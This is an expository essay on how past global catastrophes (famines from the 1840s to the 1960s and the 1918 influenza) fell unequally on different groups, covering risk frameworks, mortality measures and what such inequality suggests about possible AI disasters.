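# Unequal burdens in past global catastrophes and what they suggest about AI disasters

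## What an unequal catastrophe is and how it is measured

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms people across much of the world, such as a pandemic, a widespread famine or a nuclear war. Epidemiologists and historians count the dead of past catastrophes, and economists estimate the losses. A smaller field, existential risk studies, considers disasters that could end civilisation or the human species. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists artificial intelligence (AI) among the field's main subjects, along with biological threats, nuclear war, climate change and volcanic eruptions. Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe say it would harm everyone equally. Others answer that people thought the same of earlier catastrophes, which killed and impoverished some groups far more than others.

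Part of this disagreement comes from the word "universal", which can mean either that the danger reaches every country or that everyone suffers to the same degree. A catastrophe can be universal in the first sense without being universal in the second. For example, a virus to which nobody is immune may infect people everywhere but kill one in fifty of the infected in one town and one in a thousand in the next, because the second town has younger people and better hospitals. Unequal harm also does not mean that the better-off escaped, since a group with half its neighbours' death rate may still be living through the worst year in its history.

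### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and countermeasures

Disaster researchers explain unequal harm by distinguishing a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it. The hazard is the source of danger, such as a virus, a crop failure, radioactive fallout or a harmful AI system. Exposure describes which people and systems the hazard reaches, and how strongly. Vulnerability is how much harm a given exposure does to a person, group or country.

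The idea dates back to at least 1756, when Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that crowding in Lisbon had added to the toll of the previous year's earthquake. It became a research programme in the 1970s. In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in the journal *Nature* that social and economic conditions, more than any change in nature, explained the growing toll of disasters.

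The version of the scheme that multiplies its factors comes from a 1979 meeting in Geneva. The Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought together earthquake, flood and storm specialists, partly because UN bodies were using the same words for different things. UNDRO's studies had used "vulnerability" for the whole risk, while a UNESCO earthquake specialist used it for only one factor. UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* adopted the narrower meaning. It defines hazard as the probability that a damaging event occurs in a given place and period, and vulnerability as the degree of loss, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The people, buildings and activities in the area are the "elements at risk", which is close to what later writers call exposure. Risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and the elements at risk.

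Suppose a river has a 2% chance each year of flooding a town of 10,000 people, and a flood kills 1% of them. The expected toll is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01, or two deaths a year. A second town on the river has the same population and the same chance of flooding, but its houses are weaker and it has no warning system, so a flood there kills 5%. Its expected toll is ten deaths a year.

The textbook *At Risk*, which Wisner wrote with Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon and Ian Davis, made vulnerability central to the subject. *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter in the second edition, defines vulnerability by people's capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard. Wisner and his colleagues use a shorter "pseudo-equation", risk = hazard × vulnerability, which includes exposure without giving it a separate term. Part of their evidence is that the number of recorded disasters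 had risen in recent decades, while the number of earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not. They concede that better reporting and governments' hopes of foreign aid explain some of the rise, but think it is too steep to be explained by these alone. They also warn against inferring vulnerability directly from poverty, even though the two usually go together.

Later UN definitions spell out more factors. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) adds capacity as a fourth. For comparing catastrophes, a narrower fourth factor is more useful: the countermeasure, meaning anything that reduces harm once the hazard is known, such as a vaccine, food aid or a software repair. Countermeasures deserve separate treatment because somebody has to make them and somebody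 decides who gets them first. If *c* is the share of harm that they prevent, then:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability × (1 − *c*)

Because the factors multiply, moderate disadvantages can combine into a very large one. For example, residents of a poor district might catch a virus twice as often as those of a rich district and be twice as likely to die once infected. A vaccine might then prevent 60% of the deaths that would otherwise occur in the rich district but, because it arrives late, only 20% in the poor one. The poor district's death rate would be 2 × 2 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4), or eight times as high. Harm is equal only if the differences cancel out or the hazard is so lethal that vulnerability is close to 1 for everyone.

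The formula is a simplification because the factors influence one another. Crowded housing raises exposure, and the illnesses that go with it raise vulnerability. Wisner and colleagues also point out that people who struggle to rebuild their livelihoods after one disaster become more vulnerable to the next.

### Counting the dead

Disaster death tolls are hard to establish. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, one count put the deaths at 33 and the Los Angeles coroner counted 57, while the federal emergency agency paid death benefits to the survivors of more than 150 people. Wisner and colleagues, who report these figures, add that governments may exaggerate a toll to attract relief or understate it to avoid blame.

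Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would be expected without the catastrophe, and it can be estimated without deciding what caused each death. Researchers fit a statistical model to death records from earlier years, use it to predict deaths during the catastrophe, and subtract the prediction from the actual number. The result includes people who died indirectly. In a pandemic, as *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* notes, these include patients who could not get care for other conditions.

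The method's weakness is that expected deaths must be estimated. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* recalculated excess mortality for 2020 in 26 countries and regions, and found that changing the reference period, the method, the time unit and the kind of death rate moved the estimates enough to alter the countries' ranking. Poor countries also have the worst records, which is a more serious problem for any argument about unequal burdens. *An Ecological Study on the Mortality Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found excess-death estimates based on registries for only 97 of its 174 countries. For the other 77, including India, China and almost all the least developed countries, modellers had to impute the deaths. A comparison between rich and poor countries may therefore be between estimates based on recorded deaths and imputed ones.

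### Ratios, differences and shares

The death-rate ratio is one group's death rate divided by another's, and the absolute difference is one rate minus the other. If 2% of the poor and 1% of the rich die, the ratio is 2 and the difference is one percentage point, or ten extra deaths per thousand poor people.

Either the ratio or the difference can change while the other stays the same. If the disease becomes twice as deadly for everyone, the rates are 4% and 2%, so the ratio is still 2 but the difference has doubled. If the disease instead kills one more person in every hundred in both groups, the rates are 3% and 2%, so the ratio falls to 1.5 but the difference is unchanged. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes both properties and finds neither measure clearly better. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments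 of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) gave 40 undergraduates the same raw death rates with either a ratio or a difference beside them, and the measure could change whether a student thought inequality was growing.

The ratio between two groups' death rates doesn't show how many people died, because two deaths per million against one per million gives the same ratio as 20% against 10%. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the size of the gap, but not how large it is relative to the risk both groups face. Both measures also depend on how common death is overall. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared the poorest and richest 40% of the population in 43 low- and middle-income countries. Ratios tended to be higher where the outcome was rarer, while differences tended to be small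 where it was very rare or very common.

When an outcome is common, the ratio between rich and poor cannot be very large. If 90% of a population that is half rich and half poor has had a vaccine, the most unequal split possible is 100% of the rich and 80% of the poor, a ratio of 1.25. In Niger, where 303 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, the poor–rich ratio in child deaths was only 1.3. Houweling and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of equality, because the ratio cannot get very high when death is that common. The limit is even tighter in a disaster that kills most people. It does not explain every low ratio, however, since Kazakhstan had a ratio of 1.01 with far fewer child deaths, 48 per 1,000.

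Ratios also depend on whether one counts the people who had something or those who lacked it. In Brazil, the poorest women were more than 20 times as likely as the richest to give birth without a skilled attendant, but the richest were only 1.38 times as likely as the poorest to have one, because most births had an attendant. The absolute difference is the same size either way, but *Race and Mortality Revisited* stresses that differences also shift systematically as an outcome becomes more or less common. The safest practice is to report the ratio and the difference together with the underlying rates.

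An unequal burden can also be expressed by comparing a group's share of the deaths with its share of the population. *Variation in excess all-cause mortality by age, sex, and province* reports that half of the excess deaths in Italy's first wave of COVID-19 occurred in seven of the country's 107 provinces, home to less than 16% of its people. Excess deaths per head were therefore more than five times as high in those provinces as in the rest of Italy. This measure is easy to grasp, but it doesn't give the size of the toll or its cause. The Italian pattern largely followed where and when the virus spread, so it is evidence that exposure was unequal, but not that residents of the seven provinces were more vulnerable once infected.

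Comparing only two groups also leaves out everyone in between and ignores the size of the groups, as Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor (2022) explain in *Summary Measures of Health Inequality*. The ratio between the death rates of the poorest and richest fifths could hold steady while the death rate of the middle fifths rose towards that of the poorest. When groups have a natural order, statisticians can instead fit a curve through the rates of all of them, giving larger groups more weight, and take the difference between the curve's two ends. This measure, called the slope index, suits a social gradient, in which death or loss changes steadily as income or status falls.

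### Why age can reverse a comparison

Age is the most common reason that comparisons of death rates are misleading. Suppose the same disease strikes country A, whose population is young and poor, and country B, whose population is old and rich.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 5% | 20% |
| Risk of death, over 65 | 4% | 2% |
| Risk of death, everyone else | 0.1% | 0.05% |
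| Crude death rate | 0.295% | 0.44% |
| Death rate with B's mix of ages | 0.88% | 0.44% |

The crude death rate is deaths divided by population. For A it is 5% of 4% plus 95% of 0.1%, or 0.295%. For B it is 20% of 2% plus 80% of 0.05%, or 0.44%. Both old and young people were twice as likely to die in A as in B. B's crude rate is about 50% higher only because B has four times A's share of old people.

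Age standardisation corrects for this by recalculating the rates as if both populations had the same age mix. Applying A's risks to B's age mix gives 20% of 4% plus 80% of 0.1%, or 0.88%, which is double B's rate. Using A's age mix for both gives 0.295% for A and 0.1475% for B, again double. Both age mixes give the same ratio because A's risk is twice B's at every age. When the ratio varies with age, the result depends partly on which age mix the researcher picks.

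Both rates are valid. The crude rate is the better guide to how many people died in each country relative to its population, and the standardised rate is the better guide to how dangerous it was there for people of a given age. The distinction is essential for COVID-19 because the risk of death rose so steeply with age that older populations had higher crude rates for that reason alone, as *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* explains.

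Death counts also leave out how much life each victim lost. In the example, people under 65 make up 32% of the dead in A and 9% in B. Researchers can account for this by counting years of life lost, as *Beyond death counts* does for 28 European states. Both corrections need death counts by age, which the countries with the poorest registers are least able to supply.

### Losses of money

Economic losses raise a similar problem of scale. Rich countries have more property to lose, so ranking losses in dollars puts them at the top. Dividing by national income often reverses the ranking. In its 1980 foreword to its experts' report, UNDRO observed that in many disaster-prone developing countries, losses as a percentage of gross national product more than cancelled economic growth. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical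 loss of $200 billion. This would equal about 150% of a year's output in Kenya and about 6% in the United Kingdom, where the government could cover most of it from reserves and borrow a modest amount for the rest.

A national percentage still doesn't show who bore the losses. Wisner and colleagues write that the poor often keep everything they own (home, clothing, tools) at the site of the disaster and have little cash or credit with which to start again. If a landslide destroys an executive's insured house and a street trader's shack, the executive loses far more money but recovers far sooner. Loss as a share of household income or wealth would reflect this difference better, but few governments collect that data.

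### Three lines of inequality

Burdens can be unequal between countries, within countries, and between the people who make decisions about a danger and the people who live near it. For example, Kenya and Britain differ in how much they can borrow after a loss, while deaths per head differed several-fold between Italian provinces with the same national government and health service. A finding about one kind of inequality need not apply to the others. Two countries can have similar national averages even if there are very large gaps within each.

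The difference between deciders and bystanders is harder to measure. Landslides destroy homes in the wealthy canyons of Los Angeles and in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro and Caracas, and a count of destroyed homes would not distinguish between the two. Wisner and colleagues contrast the executive who lives in Topanga Canyon "for the view" with the slum dweller who lives on a slope because it is the nearest place to find work. After the 1985 earthquake, many working-class residents of Mexico City refused to move to the outskirts because the cost of travelling to work would have used up their earnings.

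A catastrophe is more unequal when one party creates the hazard and another is exposed to it, as when a government tests weapons near other people's homes. Comparing death rates doesn't measure this kind of inequality. Researchers also have to find out who had a say, who stood to gain and who was free to leave, and the evidence is more likely to be in archives and court files than in death registers.

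The AI disasters under debate differ enormously in size. Ireri and colleagues report that a 2025 California law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sundaram and Mani use the loss of at least 10% of the world's population as one benchmark for a global catastrophe. COVID-19 fell far short of that, as did the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4% by the highest estimate. The largest disaster under debate is an extinction-level one, which would kill all or nearly all people.

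## Famines from the 1840s to the 1960s

People long explained famine as a food shortage in which drought, flood or crop disease ruins the harvest and the whole country goes hungry. On this view, the number of deaths depends mainly on the size of the hazard and only slightly on differences in vulnerability. British officials in India still reasoned this way in the 1940s, when they tried to predict famine by comparing the grain a province had with the grain its people needed.

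### Sen's theory of entitlement

The economist Amartya Sen (1981) argued in *Poverty and Famines* that a famine might not show up in such sums, because some people can have too little food while the country as a whole has enough. He used "entitlement" to mean the food a person can legally obtain by growing, earning, buying or being given it. A person's entitlement depends on what they own, which for many is only the ability to work, and on how much food they can get in exchange for it.

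For someone who lives by selling one thing, Sen writes the most food they can obtain as:

F = q × (p ÷ f)

Here *q* is the amount sold, *p* is its price and *f* is the price of food. For a labourer, *q* is the number of days worked and *p* is the daily wage.

Suppose a farm labourer earns 60 cents a day and rice costs 20 cents a kilogram. The wage buys 3 kg, and the family needs 2 kg. If the price of rice triples while the wage stays the same, a day's work buys only 1 kg, half of what the family needs. A sharecropper, who keeps part of the crop instead of earning a wage, takes home the equivalent of 3 kg a day whatever the price. Even if a fifth of the harvest fails, the sharecropper has 2.4 kg.

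The price could triple without any fall in the harvest. If a war brings higher pay to soldiers and factory workers, they can buy more rice, and the labourer has to compete with them for it. Losing a job has the same effect as a rise in prices, since *q* falls to zero.

Sen admits that the theory leaves out looting and people who eat less than they could because of ignorance, fixed food habits or apathy, and that it explains starvation better than deaths from the epidemics that follow. Critics often say the theory is close to true by definition, because even a ruined harvest starves people by depriving them of food they would have grown or bought. Evidence can test the narrower claim that a great famine can happen with little or no fall in the food supply.

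### Bengal, 1943

Sen's main example was Bengal, then a province of British India. Japan occupied Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports to Bengal. A cyclone struck that October, and the floods and fungal disease that followed damaged the winter rice crop, which normally supplied almost three-quarters of the year's rice. The official Famine Inquiry Commission concluded that a serious rice shortage was the main cause of the famine.

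Sen added the crops available for 1943 to net imports and got a total about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above the total for 1941, when there was no famine. After he added wheat, allowed for population growth and discounted the grain that arrived late in the year, supply per person was still about 7% higher than in 1941.

Prices changed far more than supply did. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. The government was paying for military construction partly by printing money, traders and farmers were holding back rice, hoping for higher prices, and other provinces had banned grain exports. Around Bolpur, a day's wage for unskilled farm work bought about 2.5 kg of rice in December 1941 but only 0.6 kg in May 1943, because the wage had risen by 35% while the price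 of rice had risen more than fivefold.

If the theory is right, people who bought their food should have suffered more than people who grew it. The death registers did not give occupations, so Sen relied on surveys of survivors. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed a fifth of the families in 386 villages and recorded how many had become destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. K. Mukerji studied five villages in Faridpur district and also counted families that had been "wiped off" during 1943.

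| Occupation | Became destitute (386 villages) | "Wiped off" in 1943 (five villages) |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% | not listed |
| Transport | 6.0% | not listed |
| Agricultural labour | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Crafts | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Trade | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% | 6.4% |

Farm labourers were about three and a half times as likely as peasants and sharecroppers to become destitute, and in Faridpur they were about six times as likely to lose the whole family. The Faridpur figures come from only five villages, and destitution is not the same as death, but both surveys show the pattern that Sen's theory predicts. Fishermen had the additional problem that, in much of the river country, the authorities had removed boats that could carry more than ten people, to keep them out of enemy hands in case of a Japanese invasion.

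The government also chose whom to protect. It considered food for industrial Calcutta essential to the war, and by the end of 1942 it was backing schemes that supplied cheap food to employees of large firms, the railways, the port and the state. These schemes covered more than a million employees and their dependants. When attempts to buy rice at controlled prices failed, the government began buying at market prices in the countryside in March 1943, and rural prices rose sharply. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where relief organisations collected 3,363 bodies in October. At the end of the month, the government passed a law to remove the destitute from the city.

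Officials in London and Delhi had less reason to act because their estimates showed only a modest shortage. In January 1943 London turned down most of a request for ships to bring 600,000 tons of wheat to India. Ten days later the Viceroy reported telling Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". The government never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide relief under its Famine Code. According to Bengal's governor, there was not enough food for the rations the code prescribed.

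Estimates of deaths in the Bengal famine varied widely. In October 1943 the Secretary of State for India told Parliament that about 1,000 people were dying each week, though he added that the number might be higher. Incomplete death registers later showed about 26,000 excess deaths a week for the second half of the year. The Famine Inquiry Commission estimated 1.5 million deaths in all, and K. P. Chattopadhyaya of Calcutta University estimated 2.7 million. Sen estimated around 3 million. He adjusted West Bengal's registers for missing deaths, scaled the result up to the whole province and, unlike the commission, counted excess deaths until 1946. Most of the gap between his figure and the commission's comes from those later years, when epidemics were still killing people.

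Sen's critics have mostly attacked his supply figures. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick accuses him of misrepresenting his sources in more than 30 places and argues that a shortage caused the famine. The historian Mark Tauger argued in 2003 that official crop estimates were too unreliable to support Sen's conclusion. He pointed to test plots at rice research stations, where fungal disease had cut yields drastically in 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda, an economic historian of famine, also believes the shortage was real and doubts traders were hiding enough rice to explain it. He blames the authorities for putting the war ahead of relief.

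Sen's comparison with 1941 is weaker than it looks. If supply in 1943 was 5% below average and 13% above 1941, then supply in 1941 must have been about 16% below average. People may have got through that year by eating rice left over from earlier harvests, and nobody measured how much of it was left by 1943. The commission guessed that there was enough for six weeks, while one of its members believed that any surplus had run out years before.

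The critics have therefore made a good case that Sen understated the shortage. But differences in entitlement explain, as a larger shortage would not, why farm labourers fared so much worse than sharecroppers in the same villages, and why Calcutta's regular workers were fed while people from the surrounding countryside died in its streets.

### Ireland in the 1840s

Ireland's food supply undoubtedly collapsed. Potato blight destroyed part of the crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846, and returned in 1848. About a million of the country's roughly 8.5 million people died, and at least another million emigrated.

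The deaths were concentrated in the west. The economic historian Joel Mokyr estimates that about 40% of them occurred in Connacht, which had 17% of the population in 1841. Leinster, the eastern province around Dublin, had 24% of the population and about 9% of the deaths. Excess deaths per person were therefore about six times as high in Connacht as in Leinster.

Much of the difference came from how people obtained their food. Labourers and the smallest tenants, who were especially numerous in the west, lived on potatoes from tiny plots that they often paid for with their work. The blight destroyed their food, and they had little money to buy anything else. Larger farmers grew grain and raised cattle for sale, so they still had an income. Between 1845 and 1851 the number of holdings of an acre or less fell from about 135,000 to fewer than 40,000, while the number above 15 acres rose slightly.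 Emigration and eviction contributed to this fall, as well as death.

Government policy made the losses worse. From 1847, a tenant with more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the rest of the land to qualify for public relief, so many families had to choose between food and their livelihood. Ireland also continued to export grain. Banning exports would have helped most in the winter of 1846–47, before large shipments of American maize arrived, but the grain would not have replaced all the lost potatoes. By the end of 1847, Ireland was importing much more grain than it exported, but many of the poor still could not afford it.

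### The drought famines of 1876 to 1878

In the late 1870s a single climate disturbance caused droughts in India, northern China, north-eastern Brazil and parts of Africa and Australia, which makes it possible to compare how different societies fared. In *Climate and the Global Famine of 1876–78* (2018), Deepti Singh and colleagues used weather records, tree rings and climate models to trace the droughts to a record-breaking El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, combined with unusual temperatures in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans.

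Singh and colleagues put the deaths at more than 50 million. The estimates that the historian Mike Davis collected in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) are lower, at 6 to 10 million for India, 9.5 to 20 million for China and 0.5 to 1 million for Brazil, or 16 to 31 million in total. The total remains very uncertain because nobody kept reliable death records in most of the affected regions. The distribution of deaths is clearer. The mass deaths were in colonised or poor regions, while Australia's settlers went through a severe drought without mass starvation.

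Davis argues that imperial rule and world markets turned the droughts into famines. In India, peasants had to pay taxes in cash, and merchants used the new railways to carry grain towards the ports and wherever prices were highest. The Viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with trade, and wheat exports to Europe reached a record. In Madras, the government's famine delegate, Sir Richard Temple, cut the ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain a day and a small sum of money. China was not a colony, but wars and rebellions had left its government with little money and depleted granaries. Davis contrasts this with a drought in 1743–44, when the Qing state fed some two million people.

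The contrast with the 1740s is suggestive, but the drought of the 1870s was more severe. Singh and colleagues found that it was the most intense in monsoon Asia for 800 years, and even a well-run relief system might have failed. Davis's case is strongest for India, where officials allowed exports and cut rations while people were starving, and could have decided otherwise.

### Ukraine, 1932 to 1933

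During the Soviet and Chinese famines, the state, rather than the market, decided who got grain. Beginning in 1929, Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms and took a large part of their harvest to feed the cities and to export. Deaths peaked in 1933. About seven million people died across the Soviet Union, roughly 40% of them in Ukraine.

Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so much, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve it. Robert Conquest and others believe that Stalin used famine against the Ukrainians. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that a policy with no ethnic aim did the most damage in farming regions where the harvest was poor.

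Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, tested these explanations with data from Soviet archives. Official harvest figures were inflated, so they worked out the true harvest from the amount the state collected and a secret report on what share of the crop that was. They found that Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932, of which the state took 4.2 million. This left each rural person with about 0.5 kg of grain a day, less than the 0.78 kg they needed. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had about 1 kg. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own cities, everyone in Ukraine could have had 0.79 kg.

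Markevich and colleagues put losses in storage and transport at around 5%, which would remove that last margin. But their estimate of need allows for heavy work, and in the famine of 1921–22 starvation had occurred where people had less than 0.63 kg. Ukraine's harvest, though very poor, could have prevented most of the deaths.

Death rates by ethnic group are not available for the Soviet famine of 1932–33, so Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus before and during the famine. Among provinces with similar expected harvests and urban populations, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. The difference between a province with no Ukrainians and one that was entirely Ukrainian was 51 deaths per 1,000 people, more than twice the average death rate of 21 per 1,000 in normal years. The pattern also held within provinces and among Ukrainians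 living outside Ukraine. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, harvest size did not predict the death rate.

Markevich and colleagues also found that where two provinces had similar harvests, the state took more grain from the one with more Ukrainians. They attribute about half of the extra Ukrainian deaths to this. By their rough calculation, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics.

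This is strong evidence of discrimination, because it links the deaths to a decision about grain. It doesn't prove that Stalin set out to kill Ukrainians, and the 92% figure depends on inferring an ethnic group's death rate from the death rates in the places where its members lived. The study also leaves out Kazakhstan, because no reliable death records exist there for the famine years. Between 1 and 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them ethnic Kazakhs.

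The small harvest may itself have been a result of policy. The Broadstreet blog article *Stalin's Famine* describes a 2021 study in which Naumenko found that weather did not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest. Among districts with similar land, weather and past productivity, those with more collective farms had more deaths.

### China, 1959 to 1961

China's famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine on record. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country quickly. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, had no private stores of grain and could not legally leave to look for food elsewhere.

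Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. The remaining food averaged 2,329 calories per person a day. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. The lower figure is a very low standard for people doing farm work, but the average supply exceeded the higher one too. Millions could have starved only if the food was very unevenly distributed among rural areas.

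Surprisingly, regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state decided how much food to take. It estimated each region's harvest from past years, planned to leave peasants enough to keep working, and took the rest. Productive regions therefore owed a larger share of their expected crop. If the harvest was poor, the state could not easily adjust the amount, because communications were slow and officials did not trust local reports.

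For example, suppose planners expect a harvest of 400 kg of grain per person in a fertile region and 250 kg in a poor one. They want to leave 200 kg per person in each, so they demand 200 kg from the fertile region and 50 kg from the poor one. The harvest then falls 30% short in both places, to 280 kg and 175 kg. If the state still takes what it planned, the fertile region is left with 80 kg per person and the poor region with 125 kg, so the region that grew more food has less to eat.

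Local officials had exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward, which could have created a false link between production and deaths. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated production from weather, land and population. They also used the 1990 census to identify counties with unusually few survivors born in the famine years, and found the same pattern. They calculate that rigid grain quotas explain 32–43% of the deaths. James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16% to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

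Unlike in Ukraine, the deaths had little ethnic pattern, and the peasants who died belonged to the class that had brought the Communist Party to power. The government also cut city dwellers' rations, but usually not below what they needed to survive. A government can starve a group without being hostile to it if the group cannot refuse its demands or correct its mistakes in time.

### Women and men, and death by disease

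Women usually survived better than men, even though they had less power and wealth in most of these societies. Power and wealth alone therefore did not determine who survived. In *Women live longer than men even during severe famines and epidemics* (2018), Virginia Zarulli and colleagues compared the life expectancy of men and women in seven populations that had suffered famine, epidemics or slavery. Life expectancy is how long a newborn would live on average if the death rates of that period lasted for life.

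According to *Sex differences in severity and mortality from COVID-19*, life expectancy during Ireland's famine fell to 18.7 years for men and 22.4 for women. In Sweden's famine of 1772–73, it was 17.2 years for men and 18.8 for women. In Ukraine in 1933, it fell to 7.3 years for males and, in Zarulli and colleagues' data, 10.9 for females. Most of the female survival advantage came from lower death rates among baby girls, at an age when differences in behaviour could hardly have mattered. Zarulli and colleagues take this as evidence of a biological advantage, although its size varied with social conditions.

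The evidence from Bengal is less clear. A survey of destitute people in Calcutta found almost two dead men for every dead woman, but a survey of 2,622 families found higher mortality among women. In the death registers that Sen examined, men's share of the excess deaths in 1943–46 was the same as their share of deaths before the famine. On this evidence, the famine raised the death rates of both sexes by about the same proportion.

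Infectious diseases also killed people who had enough to eat. In Ireland, typhus and other fevers spread through crowded workhouses and along the roads, and killed many doctors and clergymen who cared for the sick. In Bengal, deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst of the starvation, while farmers were bringing in a record harvest. Malaria and cholera were spreading, and smallpox worsened in the following two springs. Calcutta's regular residents had mostly been protected from starvation, but Sen found excess deaths among them too in the epidemics after 1943.

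Epidemics do not always follow famine, however. Disease played only a small part in China's famine. Meng and colleagues attribute this to earlier public health measures, the insecticide DDT and restrictions on travel. Those restrictions also prevented hungry peasants from leaving in search of food.

### Why the size of the shock is a poor guide

Access to food and political power often affected the number of deaths more than the size of the harvest did. Bengal's famine came in 1943, although the province had less food in 1941, even on the figures most favourable to Sen's critics among those he examined. In China, food production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. Later falls of 5–10% did not lead to famine, partly because the state was taking much less grain from the countryside and importing more. Sen similarly argues that without social security, millions of unemployed people in Britain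 and the United States would have gone hungry in the 1970s, however much food the shops had.

Fair distribution can prevent famine only if there is enough food to distribute. The Irish blight and the droughts of the 1870s came much closer to leaving too little food for everyone than China's poor harvest did, and a nuclear war could cause a far worse shortage. A failure of payment systems caused by AI would be more like the Bengal famine, in which, as Sen notes, people died outside well-stocked food shops.

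## The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920

Famine mostly spared people who had land, money or a protected job, but an airborne virus can infect people whatever they own. The influenza of 1918 spread around the world in less than a year. In most places a mild wave came in the northern spring and summer of 1918, the deadliest wave that autumn and a weaker one early in 1919. Doctors had no antiviral drugs, no effective vaccine and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many of their patients. For decades, many researchers wrote that the pandemic had killed rich and poor at about the same rate.

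### The belief in an egalitarian disease

*An egalitarian disease?* (Mamelund, 2004) traces the belief that the pandemic struck all classes equally to 1918 itself. People who held this belief reasoned that the virus was new, so hardly anyone of any class was immune. Influenza normally kills the very young and the old, but this time death rates rose most among people aged 20 to 40, and doctors reported that it seemed to strike the strongest and healthiest. Poverty did not seem to explain such deaths well. Famous people also fell ill, including the king of Spain, and Prince Erik of Sweden died at 29. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg, 2021) found the same argument in social histories written between 1970 and 1990, which relied on anecdotes like these and on figures for whole populations.

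None of these observations compares the death rates of rich and poor. A king's illness is evidence that exposure was very wide, but he might still have had a better chance of recovery than a poor man. The age pattern doesn't settle the question either, because young adults can be the worst-hit age group in two countries even if their death rate is ten times as high in one as in the other. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*, suggest that the scale of the pandemic and its "universal pattern of young adult mortality" arguably make local differences trivial. But in their tables, the death rate is about 1 per 1,000 in Argentina and more than 200 per 1,000 in Western Samoa.

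In late 1918, American survey-takers went from house to house in nine towns and cities and recorded illness and death among almost 95,000 white residents. They also classed each household, by impression, as well-to-do, moderate, poor or very poor. Edgar Sydenstricker analysed the results in 1931 and found that poorer people had been more likely both to fall ill and to die. According to Mamelund, surveys of this kind in the United States and in Bergen, Norway, found a larger gap between richer and poorer people in the share of patients who died than in the share of people who fell ill. A similar study of four English cities found no clear relationship between influenza and occupation or crowding.

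### Death rates by country

Nobody knows how many people the pandemic killed. In the 1920s the bacteriologist Edwin Oakes Jordan put the total at about 21.5 million. A 1991 estimate was 25 to 39 million. Johnson and Mueller raised the estimate to about 50 million and added that it could be as high as 100 million. Later calculations from registers of all deaths have produced totals as low as 17 million.

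Estimates of the death toll differ mainly because most victims lived in places with poor records. Johnson and Mueller estimate 18.5 million deaths in India alone and 4 to 9.5 million in China, though one historian has argued that the pandemic largely missed China. Even in a well-run colonial port, most influenza deaths could be left out of the official count. Singapore officially reported 844 influenza deaths in 1918, but *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City* estimates between 2,870 and 6,656.

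Colonial reports often left out rural and indigenous people, which would make the gap between rich and poor countries look smaller than it was. Where only one district or group had usable records, historians sometimes applied its death rate to the whole country, which would make the gap look larger than it was if that district or group was unusually hard hit.

The table gives death rates for some of the places in Johnson and Mueller's survey. India's rate is recalculated from the survey's figures for deaths and population.

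| Place | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 1.2 |
| Australia | 2.7 |
| Denmark | 4.1 |
| England and Wales | 5.8 |
| United States | 6.5 |
| Japan | 7.0 |
| Italy | 10.7 |
| Mexico | 20.6 |
| Indonesia | 30.4 |
| South Africa | 44.3 |
| India | about 60 |

Poorer countries generally had higher death rates, but there were exceptions. Japan was much poorer than the United States and lost almost the same share of its people.

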